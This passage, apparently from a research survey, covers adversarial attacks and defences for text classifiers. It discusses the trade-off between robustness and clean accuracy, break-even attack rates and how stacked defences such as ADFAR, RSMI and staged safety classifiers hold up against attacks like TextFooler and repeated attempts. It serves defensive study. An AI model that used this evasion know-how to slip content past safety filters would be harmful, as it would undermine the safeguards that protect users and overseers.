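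- **Have people label a sample of the altered texts**, including those the defended model got "right". Without that check, a model that ignores real changes of meaning looks the same as one that ignores harmless changes of wording.

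## Whether robustness must cost accuracy on clean text

A defence can pass all of those tests and still make a classifier less accurate on clean text, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Some argue that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict on some tasks, so no training method or combination of defences could prevent the loss. Others argue that the loss comes from too little data or poor training, and that better methods could remove it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the trade-off as a fundamental limit on language models. However, researchers developed most of the theory for images, and some of its assumptions may not hold for text.

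### A task on which the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented task on which no classifier can do well both with and without an attack. Each input is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1.

- The first number equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise.
- Each of the remaining numbers gives only a faint hint. If there are 10,000 of them, each might be random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class.

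An ordinary classifier can average the 10,000 weak numbers, which cancels most of the noise and gives the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 might move the first number from 1 to 0.94, which makes no difference, so the classifier that uses it is still right 95% of the time. But the same attack moves the average of the weak numbers from about 0.03 to about −0.03, so the averaging classifier is right only 0.1% of the time.

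Mixing the two strategies doesn't solve the problem. If the first number is correct and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, the input looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose first number is wrong. A classifier must give both inputs the same answer, so it gets one wrong. Inputs with a correct first number are 19 times as common as the rest, so each percentage point of clean accuracy given up adds at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. With 99% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%, and with 96% it can't exceed 76%.

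More data would not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it is part of the task. But the argument assumes that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the weak features at once. In text, near-synonyms might act as weak features. Shoppers who call a product "cheap" are probably less pleased with it than those who call it "inexpensive". Training a classifier to ignore the substitution prevents it from using that difference.

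### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack, which they call robust error, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but which lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push across. When Wang and Lin attacked an undefended BERT model with TextFooler on SST-2, its natural error was 8.5% and its measured boundary error was 84.9%.

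This equation is true of every classifier, so it doesn't prove that reducing one part increases the other. To show that this can happen, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are points on a line and the correct class alternates in strips as wide as the attacker's reach. A perfect classifier has 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack, because the attacker can always move a point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack.

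Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose a balance between the two errors:

loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term penalises wrong answers on the unaltered input x. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for x and for its worst permitted alteration x′. On CIFAR-10, raising the second term's weight, 1/λ, from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 increased accuracy under attack by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. On the easier MNIST digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

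### Arguments that blame data or training

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't resemble these invented tasks. They measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, even the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as an attacker is allowed to move an image.

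If an attacker moves an image by at most ε, and images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, the altered image is still closest to its own class. A classifier that picks the closest class is therefore right with or without an attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) builds on this result to argue that, in theory, such a classifier can also certify its robustness efficiently.

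The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but training may not find it. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary model classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly. Their adversarially trained model classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, but only 83.5% of clean test images. They conclude that robustly trained models generalise poorly to new images.

Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's clean accuracy on SVHN from 92.4% to 95.2% and its accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10, no robust method gained as much as two points of clean accuracy from dropout.

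*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that even correct extra examples can mislead a model when data are scarce. Suppose the true rule is 1 × A + 0.2 × B, but the training data reveal nothing about A or B, so the model gives both a weight of 0. Training then adds an altered example with A = B = 1 and the correct answer, 1.2. The simplest rule that fits this example gives both features a weight of 0.6, which is further from B's true weight of 0.2 than 0 was.

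The weight on A is now closer to its true value, but the weight on B is off by 0.4 instead of 0.2. If B has over seven times the variance of A in ordinary data, the model's predictions get worse overall. With enough data, the model would learn both weights correctly.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They recommend robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs and the robust model trains on these as well as the original data. They prove that this removes the loss in linear regression, and on CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with standard adversarial training. Unlabelled text is easy to collect, so the method would be practical for text classifiers.

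Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, blame the loss of clean accuracy on how training treats images close to the decision boundary. When they altered those images less during training, robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy improved.

Despite this work, robust image models are still less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones, and all 186 had lower clean accuracy than the median ordinary model for their dataset. The average gap to the best ordinary model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points across four tests.

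These gaps overstate how much robustness reduces accuracy on clean text, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs. The average gap between robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar design was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, and two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points each. In the largest test, the robust system closest in accuracy to the best ordinary model combined a robust and a non-robust classifier.

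### Which assumptions hold for text

Yang and colleagues' argument requires that an attacker can never turn two inputs with different labels into the same input. They could check this for images by measuring the distances between those with different labels, but whether it holds for text depends on the list of permitted substitutions.

Suppose an attacker's synonym list links "moving" to "sentimental" and "sentimental" to "mawkish". The attacker can then turn both "a moving story", which is praise, and "a mawkish story", which is criticism, into "a sentimental story". The classifier can give that text only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two, however much data it is trained on. Such collisions should be more common in short texts, because a longer review usually contains other words that show whether it is positive. Nobody seems to have counted them in the standard datasets.

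The substitutions that attack programs make also change meaning more often than the theory allows. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual substitutions from four attacks on BERT, and estimated from those judgements that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. A change of meaning doesn't always change the label, as Jin and colleagues' judges showed, but a model trained to ignore these substitutions will learn some wrong labels. Part of the trade-off measured on text may therefore come from flawed attacks.

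Training a model to ignore synonym swaps can also make it ignore changes that alter the meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) tested this on QQP, a set of question pairs that a classifier labels as duplicates or not. As SAFER training made the model more robust to synonym swaps, the model became more likely to miss an added or deleted "not". The same test on MNLI showed no significant trade-off, so here too it depends on the task.

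### Plausible texts and impossible vectors

Robust training can alter an input's words or the vectors that represent them. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" gives a plausible text, but shifting the vector for "funny" slightly usually gives a vector that matches no word. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) applies a related idea, the off-manifold conjecture, which holds that adversarial examples tend to lie outside the region that natural inputs occupy.

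Clean accuracy depends only on the model's answers to real texts. If no real text produces a certain vector, the model's answer there can't directly affect clean accuracy. A plausible altered text, however, might appear in the test set, perhaps with a different label, so forcing the model to give a particular answer for it can lower clean accuracy. If the forced label is right, the altered text is useful extra data. This suggests that small vector shifts should reduce clean accuracy very little, while the effect of word substitutions should depend on their quality.

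Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared both kinds of training on BERT. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, also produces plausible texts but isn't designed to fool the model. The table gives clean accuracy and the average success rate of four attacks, both in per cent.

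| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attack success | MR, clean | MR, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 62.0 |
| Word substitutions (A2T) | 92.6 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 56.1 |
| Word substitutions (A2T, words from BERT) | 92.7 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 57.2 |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 92.6 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 56.1 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 56.5 |
| Vector shifts (PGD) | 93.8 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 60.5 |

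All three substitution methods lowered clean accuracy, and Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some of the altered texts no longer fit their original labels. Yoo and Qi had found that training on A2T's synonyms could raise clean accuracy, so even the same method doesn't always lower it. Vector shifts raised clean accuracy but gave little or no protection. MR has only about 1,000 test sentences, so differences of about a point on it could be due to chance.

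On IMDB, back-translation cut the average attack success rate by 22 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05, which is the strongest evidence in the table against an unavoidable trade-off. Altinisik and colleagues think it worked well there because long reviews yield good and varied paraphrases. The benefit was much smaller on the short MR sentences.

Their PGD test is weaker evidence about vector shifts in general, because it limited each shift to a length of 0.003. Li and colleagues had found that such short shifts add little protection and that much longer ones add a lot. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested longer shifts in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*. As they increased PGD's step size on SST-2, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until the training no longer worked.

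They explain this with an approximation. If PGD takes K steps δ₁, …, δ_K, each α times the gradient, the loss it trains on is roughly

L(shifted vectors) ≈ L(original vectors) + (1/α) Σₜ ‖δₜ‖²

Training is close to ordinary when the steps are short, because the first term dominates. Long steps make the second term dominate, and the model then learns less about classifying the original texts.

The table gives their BERT results, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under TextFooler second. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question.

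| Dataset (training examples) | Ordinary | FreeLB | PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (25,000) | 91.2 / 24.5 | 92.1 / 27.5 | 90.4 / 26.3 | 88.3 / 25.5 |
| SST-2 (67,349) | 92.3 / 8.1 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 89.1 / 13.0 | 87.2 / 9.5 |
| QNLI (105,000) | 90.6 / 8.8 | 89.6 / 14.4 | 87.0 / 11.3 | 86.2 / 9.5 |
| AG News (120,000) | 91.9 / 20.5 | 91.2 / 32.3 | 90.8 / 37.2 | 89.4 / 33.9 |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 5.1 points and gave substantial protection only on AG News. Zhu, Liu and colleagues' method, which learns how much weight to give each step, protected better. Their claim that it does not sacrifice clean accuracy holds mostly in comparison with other robust training. On SST-2, their version of PGD had 89.0% clean accuracy, more than three points below ordinary BERT. Their version of TA-VAT lost only 0.8 points of clean accuracy and gained 10.3 points under TextFooler.

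The loss on AG News conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, in which PGD and FreeLB++ both raised clean accuracy. Undefended BERT scored 94.5% in their study and 91.9% in this one, so other differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

### Why some text methods raise clean accuracy

*PerturbScore* (2023) notes that early work reported better clean accuracy from vector shifts without explaining it. The gain may arise because the shifts act as extra training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when they had many. Developers often fine-tune text classifiers on fairly small datasets, so adversarial training may raise clean accuracy for these classifiers too.

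Zhu, Liu and colleagues' FreeLB results fit this explanation, since clean accuracy rose only on IMDB, the smallest of the four training sets. Their TA-VAT results do not, because TA-VAT lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 and raised it on the two larger datasets. Li and colleagues' FreeLB++ result on AG News doesn't fit either, because clean accuracy rose even though the dataset has 120,000 training texts.

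Altinisik and colleagues offer another explanation, that vector shifts make parts of the network specialise in particular kinds of word. In a BERT model trained with PGD to label parts of speech, 60% of the words that most activated the "adjective" units were adjectives, up from 13% with ordinary training. But for past-tense verbs, the share fell from 100% to 0%. This is weak evidence, because the tests used only 5 to 18 words per category and the task wasn't sentiment classification.

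Shifting word embeddings need not reduce accuracy on clean text, even when the shifts point towards existing words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricted shifts to these directions, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The length of the shift may therefore matter more than its direction.

### The break-even attack rate

Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs in practice are natural, so a designer may sensibly choose an ordinary model if robustness costs accuracy. The break-even attack rate shows when that choice is right, and its formula comes from counting errors. If attackers alter a share a of the inputs, a defence that loses c points of clean accuracy and gains g under attack adds errors at a rate of (1 − a)c and prevents them at a rate of a·g. It reduces total errors when

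a·g > (1 − a)·c, or a > c / (c + g)

The 8-bit BERT model that Xu and colleagues tested on MNLI lost 3.8 points of accuracy on clean text and gained 32.1 under TextFooler, so the gain offsets the loss when 10.6% of inputs are attacked (3.8 / 35.9).

On SST-2, ATINTER lost 0.4 points of accuracy on clean text, and its gain in robustness converts to 17.6 points of accuracy under attack. It therefore breaks even when about 2.2% of inputs are attacked. The clean-text loss is only four texts in a thousand, so chance alone could double the break-even rate or reduce it to zero.

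By the same formula, TRADES breaks even when about 16% of inputs are attacked on AG News, but 80% on SST-2. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, giving up one point of clean accuracy gains at most 19 points of accuracy under attack, so no defence that gives up clean accuracy can break even when fewer than 5% of inputs are attacked.

These break-even rates apply only if the classifier faces the same attack as in the test. ATINTER gained only about 0.1 points against BAE, so its break-even rate for that attack is roughly 75%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes a > c / (c + k·g). With k = 10, the quantized model's break-even rate drops from 10.6% to 1.2%.

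### What average clean accuracy can hide

Yang and colleagues also warn that average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare classes. If 2% of messages are threats and a defence lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one point. A one-point loss would be much less worrying on a balanced test set with two classes.

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarially trained models were more accurate on some classes than on others. It also cites work on whether certified defences against word substitution could make text classifiers fairer, so robust training might help some groups of users as well as harm others.

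No study seems to have measured how these defences affect accuracy on different dialects. This is worth checking because filters such as FGWS replace rare words with common ones, and a dialect word may be rare in the training data but ordinary to the writer.

### An experiment that could settle the question for text

The existing studies change the kind of alteration, its size and the dataset all at once. A better experiment would separate them.

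1. Choose a large dataset and have people check a list of substitutions, keeping only those that leave the label unchanged.
2. Count how often texts with different labels can turn into the same altered text. This gives a minimum error rate under attack that no training can remove.
3. Train some models on the approved substitutions, some on vector shifts and some on clean text only. Use training sets from 1,000 texts to several hundred thousand, with several random starts for each.
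4. Attack every model afresh with rescaled scores, and compare the clean accuracy of robust models that do equally well under attack, both overall and for each class.

If the loss of clean accuracy shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, limited data caused it. If the loss persists at every size but differs between training methods that protect equally well, the training methods are causing it. If it levels off at about the same value for every method, and the errors are concentrated on texts involved in collisions or on word choices like "cheap" and "inexpensive", the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy is probably part of the task.

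## Whether defences add up when they are combined

Each defence described so far stops some attacks and misses others, so using several at once is a natural next step. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose that each of two layers, tested alone, stops 60% of attacks. The share they stop together is

1 − P(first fails) × P(second fails when the first has failed)

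Suppose two defences each stop 60% of attacks. If they fail independently, the second misses 40% of the attacks that get past the first, so together they stop 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. If they fail on the same texts, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 60%.

Clean accuracy falls much more slowly. If two layers each turn a different 1% of correct answers into errors, about 98% of those answers remain correct. Five independent layers of this kind would stop 99% of attacks and keep 95% of the correct answers.

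Text defences share some weaknesses, however. ATINTER and the word-frequency filter FGWS were both weakest against the BAE attack, which substitutes words that fit their context, so combining them would probably add little protection against it. RTD-Guard looks like a better addition to either, since it caught 98% of BAE's texts when the attacker could not query it.

Attackers can also try again. If each altered version of a review has a 16% chance of getting past both layers, and the chances are independent, an attacker who tries 20 versions succeeds 97% of the time. The second layer slows the attacker down by raising the average number of attempts needed from 2.5 to about 6, but the two layers together protect far less against repeated attempts than against a single attempt, which they block 84% of the time.

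### Detectors that fail on the same images

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining weak defences for image classifiers produces a strong one. One of their ensembles combined three detectors that other teams had designed separately. The first is a network trained to distinguish altered images from originals. The second is a similar network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, and the third checks for unusual values in the last hidden layer.

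He et al. made images that fooled the classifier and one of three detectors, then tested them on the other two. The table shows what percentage of each set also fooled the other detectors.

| Images made to fool | Image detector | Inner-layer detector | Last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Inner-layer detector | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Last-layer detector | 21 | 18 | 100 |

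The last-layer detector is almost useless as a backup, because it misses 96% of the images that get past the image detector. The image and inner-layer detectors miss fewer of the same images, and each catches about half of the images made to fool the other.

But even that partial independence gave little protection against an attacker who targeted all three detectors at once. The average change needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see. Testing each detector on attacks made for another can therefore make a combination look much stronger than it is.

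He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, a system whose parts should complement each other. One part reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few. The system flags an image if the classifier's answers for the original and processed versions differ too much.

Every attack on the combined system succeeded. On handwritten digits, an attacker had to change the image by 4.76 on average to beat the combination, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the combination took a smaller change to beat than colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95), probably because the attack on colour reduction was flawed. That attack had no gradient to follow through the rounding and relied partly on chance.

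*ATHENA* (2020) argues, by contrast, that two or three defences are too few to cover every kind of attack, but that many diverse ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. Its method trains each classifier on data altered by a different transformation and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Adding classifiers makes shared failures less likely for a fixed set of attacks, but it also multiplies the computation for each prediction. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues described earlier show that an attacker can target an ensemble as a whole.

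### When a later step undoes an earlier one

Defences that act on a text one after another leave each other intact, but two defences that both change the model's weights may interfere with each other. Xu and colleagues, whose 8-bit BERT models were described earlier, combined quantization with knowledge distillation and with two ways of making BERT faster: removing attention heads, and module replacing, which gradually swaps BERT's layers for a smaller set during training.

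The table gives their results on MNLI, with accuracy in per cent and speed relative to the original model.

| Steps, in order | Clean | TextFooler | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Quantization | 80.7 | 40.2 | 1.8 |
| Quantization, distillation | 84.1 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Heads removed, distillation | 84.2 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| Heads removed, distillation, quantization | 80.8 | 38.4 | 2.2 |
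| Module replacing with distillation | 82.6 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Module replacing with distillation, quantization | 80.2 | 36.5 | 3.6 |

Distillation after quantization restored nearly all the clean accuracy but removed all the robustness. It trains the rounded model to reproduce the output probabilities of the original model, which is easy to fool. Like the further training described earlier, it also removes the mismatch between the weights and the rounding. When quantization comes last, that mismatch remains, and the model stays robust but does not recover the lost clean accuracy.

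Xu and colleagues recommend applying quantization last when an application needs both speed and robustness. The result is faster than quantization alone but not a stronger defence. With heads removed, clean accuracy is 0.1 points higher, but accuracy under attack is 1.8 points lower. Distillation had raised the pruned model's clean accuracy from 80.9% to 84.2%, but quantization then lowered it by 3.4 points.

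The earlier doubts about the 40.2% apply here too, because TextFooler's average number of queries again barely rose, to 90.9 for the three-step model with heads removed.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a set of rules called Def\Con for predicting when one defence will spoil another. They study defences against different risks, such as adversarial examples, stolen models and leaks of private training data. They excluded pairs with the same goal, so their results do not show whether two defences against altered text add up. Their explanation of conflicts is still useful:

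- **Both defences act at the same stage** (before, during or after training). They conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because it overwrites what the earlier one did.
- **The defences act at different stages.** They conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, an owner can train a model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small white patch, as proof of ownership. A later defence against tampered training data may make the model forget the patch.
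- **Neither applies.** The rules predict no conflict.

The first rule fits Xu and colleagues' result if distillation after quantization counts as a second change to a finished model. The rules were right for 27 of 30 previously untested pairs of defences, all on image classifiers. One of the three errors involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes some of the model's weights to erase hidden triggers that an attacker has planted.

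Duddu and colleagues expected no conflict between adversarial training and pruning, but pruning cut accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on small pictures of clothing and from 37.4% to 0% on photographs of faces. Changing the settings did not help. They suspect that the weights storing planted triggers, which pruning is meant to remove, overlap with those that adversarial training relies on.

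Clean accuracy rose at the same time, from 86.9% to 90.4% on clothing and from 73.4% to 80.3% on faces, close to the undefended models' accuracy. Distillation after quantization produced the same pattern in BERT. If a second step restores the clean accuracy lost to a defence, it may also have removed the defence. A developer who quantizes an adversarially trained classifier should therefore repeat the attacks on the quantized version before relying on it.

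### Adversarial training with a raised temperature

Two defences can also be applied in a single training run, so that a later one does not overwrite an earlier one. Raina and colleagues combined a training temperature of 200 with several kinds of adversarial training. They calibrated every model before attacking it and used gradient normalisation because it limited the loss of clean accuracy at high temperatures.

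The table shows DeBERTa's percentage accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes before and after the temperature was raised. The attacked texts in the last row came from DeepWordBug, which inserts typos.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6 → 87.6 | 18.8 → 26.8 | 21.1 → 35.2 |
| PGD | 88.6 → 87.8 | 17.7 → 24.6 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 → 88.0 | 19.5 → 25.2 | 24.5 → 31.5 |
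| ASCC | 87.8 → 86.4 | 15.1 → 27.4 | 26.8 → 33.5 |
| Attacked texts added | 87.1 → 87.1 | 22.4 → 26.9 | 37.4 → 36.4 |

The higher temperature improved every method against attacks it had not trained on. The drop in clean accuracy ranged from almost nothing for training on attacked texts to 1.4 points for ASCC. The model trained on DeepWordBug's texts became about one point less accurate against DeepWordBug, but a difference that small could be chance.

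Raina and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other, because a higher temperature improves adversarial training. However, adversarial training added almost nothing to what the higher temperature achieved alone. Under TextFooler, the higher temperature alone gives 26.8%, and the four combinations give between 24.6% and 27.4%. Under DeepWordBug, only the model trained on that attack beats temperature alone, by 1.2 points.

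If the gains from attacked texts and temperature had been independent, accuracy under TextFooler would have been about 30%, but it was 26.9%. The standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points for temperature alone, so a modest benefit from combining them could have gone undetected. On these figures, though, the combination is a worse choice than temperature alone, because its break-even attack rate under TextFooler is 15%, compared with 11%.

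### ADFAR, a detector that decides when to intervene

Combining defences that do different jobs should work better than combining two training methods. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) presents such a system, ADFAR, which combines training on attacked texts, a detector and random replacement of words.

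1. BERT reads the text and gives two outputs, a label and a judgement on whether someone has altered the text.
2. If the text looks unaltered, the label stands.
3. Otherwise, the program selects 30% of the words, starting with rare ones. It finds each word's 20 closest synonyms, keeps the ten most common, and picks one at random as the replacement.
4. BERT classifies the new version, and that label is final.

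In the earlier film-review example, the program might replace "toasty" with "hot" or "warm", chosen at random, so an attacker can't be sure which words the classifier will read.

Bao and colleagues prepared BERT for this by training it on original texts, TextFooler's altered versions, and randomised copies of both. The detector shares BERT's layers and adds only a small output. Predictions took 18.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 15.7 for ordinary BERT and 27.6 with SAFER.

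Bao and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | MR, clean | MR, TextFooler | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 86.2 | 16.9 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 85.6 | 34.6 | 92.6 | 48.8 |
| Every text randomised as well | 85.0 | 72.8 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| Only flagged texts randomised | 86.6 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

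Randomisation provides most of the protection, and the detector recovers most of the clean accuracy that randomisation loses. In a separate test on SST-2, the detector caught 90% of altered texts and wrongly flagged about 12% of clean ones, assuming equal numbers of each. Randomising every text lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, so randomising 12% of clean texts should lower it by about a quarter of a point, to about 92.4%. The measured clean accuracy was 92.3%.

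The detector also misses some attacks, which lowered accuracy under attack by 6.8 points on MR and 8.8 on SST-2. On SST-2, the version with the detector makes fewer errors overall than randomising every input if attackers alter less than about 16% of inputs, and more errors above that.

Bao and colleagues say that ADFAR does not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Their main results support this on MR and IMDB, where clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but it fell by 0.7 points on SST-2 and 1.4 on MNLI. These losses are small relative to the reported gains on attacked text, which would offset them on both datasets if about 2% of inputs were attacked.

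ATINTER's developers got much worse results when they tested ADFAR for *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*. The table converts their scores into accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Clean | TextFooler | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 89.9 | 4.4 → 17.5 | 16% |
| MR | 84.2 → 82.4 | 9.0 → 14.4 | 25% |
| MNLI | 83.5 → 78.1 | 0.9 → 8.2 | 43% |
| AG News | 94.9 → 92.4 | 17.3 → 53.9 | 6% |

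Under the TextBugger attack, ADFAR made BERT easier to fool on both film-review datasets. These results disagree with Bao and colleagues' partly because their TextFooler attack was weaker. It left undefended BERT with 39.8% accuracy on SST-2, compared with only 4.4% in these tests.

That can't be the whole explanation. On MR, the undefended scores were closer, at 16.9% and 9.0%, yet ADFAR scored 66.0% in one study and 14.4% in the other. Differences in how the two teams trained or ran ADFAR may account for the rest. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither the 66.0% score nor the claim that ADFAR preserves clean accuracy is a safe basis for choosing it.

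### RSMI, noise inside the model and masks on the text

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) combines two defences in a system called RSMI. The first adds random noise to the output of several of the model's layers. The second uses gradients to find the words in the input that most affect the prediction, and masks a few of them.

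RSMI then predicts in two steps. It classifies one masked version several times with different noise and accepts the majority label if the vote is clear enough. If the vote is too close, it masks different combinations of the influential words and classifies many more versions. Most clean texts should get a clear vote in the first step, so the extra computation goes mainly to uncertain ones.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with RSMI, with and without masking at prediction time. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

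| Model and dataset | Ordinary | Noise, no masks | Noise and masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 90.6 / 5.9 | 91.0 / 34.9 | 92.2 / 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.1 / 0.5 | 93.3 / 47.0 | 93.0 / 73.4 |
| BERT, AG News | 93.9 / 16.8 | 92.6 / 60.4 | 92.7 / 63.2 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 93.9 / 23.9 | 94.1 / 66.4 | 94.3 / 74.1 |

Masking added more than 20 points on IMDB and between 3 and 8 on AG News, and only BERT on AG News lost more than 0.1 points of clean accuracy. The comparison measures only the effect of masking at prediction time, because the version without masks was also trained on masked texts.

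Moon and colleagues also tested masking without the noise or the two-step procedure. TextFooler-style attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time, even when the program masked five words. Masking therefore seems to need the noise to be useful, which would make the combination stronger than its parts suggest.

The noise may also work by hiding which word substitutions help the attacker. Moon and colleagues found this problem in a simpler defence that masks words at random. With four words masked, attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the defence used one randomly masked copy of the text and 83% when it averaged the scores from 50 copies. Averaging made the scores steadier, so the attacker could see which substitutions helped. They concluded that most of the apparent protection came from disrupting the attacker's search.

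The RSMI tests averaged raw scores in the second step to reduce this effect. But the two-step procedure itself raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64% to 74.1%, which the paper attributes to the attacker's difficulty in estimating the best direction. The paper did not test an attack that submits each trial text several times and averages the answers, which would show how much of the gain is real.

Moon and colleagues increased the noise, the number of noisy layers and the number of masks separately, so their results show how the gain from each changes as it increases. The gains in the table come from their attack success rates.

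| Change | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack gained | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy layers, from 3 to 5 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 1% |
| Noise level, from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 4% |
| Masked words, from 2 to 4 | 0.57 | 2.5 | 19% |

The extra masks were added at the higher noise level, which had already stopped many attacks, leaving fewer for the masks to stop. A developer who expects few attacks should therefore add noisy layers first and keep the number of masks low.

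In the same tests, the simpler defence of adding attacked texts to BERT's training data raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News to 54.9% with no loss of clean accuracy. RSMI scored another 8.3 points higher under attack but lost 1.2 points on clean text, so the more complex defence improves overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than about 13% of inputs.

### Filters in stages

ADFAR and RSMI both apply their more disruptive or compute-intensive step only to suspicious texts. The result of combining such stages depends on the rule that joins them. For example, two detectors might each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 10% of clean texts, with independent errors.

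| Rule for blocking a text | Attacks caught | Clean texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags it | 99% | 19% |
| Both detectors flag it | 81% | 1% |

The first rule is better when missed attacks are the main concern, and the second when turning away honest users is. A developer can get closer to both goals by running a very sensitive detector first, then a very accurate one on the inputs it flags. The first detector catches nearly every attack but also raises many false alarms, most of which the second clears. The second detector can be large and slow because it runs on only a small share of the traffic.

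Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has built filters on this principle. Its Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, use one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They block harmful exchanges and don't correct labels, so these figures show the drawbacks of staged filtering but not its effect on the accuracy of a sentiment or topic classifier.

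The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates each reply in the context of the conversation. A lightweight classifier checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computation. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Running classifiers in stages can therefore make a strong filter practical and keep false alarms rare, provided that the first stage misses few attacks.

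### A factorial experiment

Most of these studies add parts one at a time, which can't show whether each part's effect depends on the others. ADFAR's published ablation adds randomisation only to a model already trained on attacked texts, so it doesn't report the effect of randomisation on an ordinary BERT model. A factorial experiment tests every combination, including each part alone and no parts at all.

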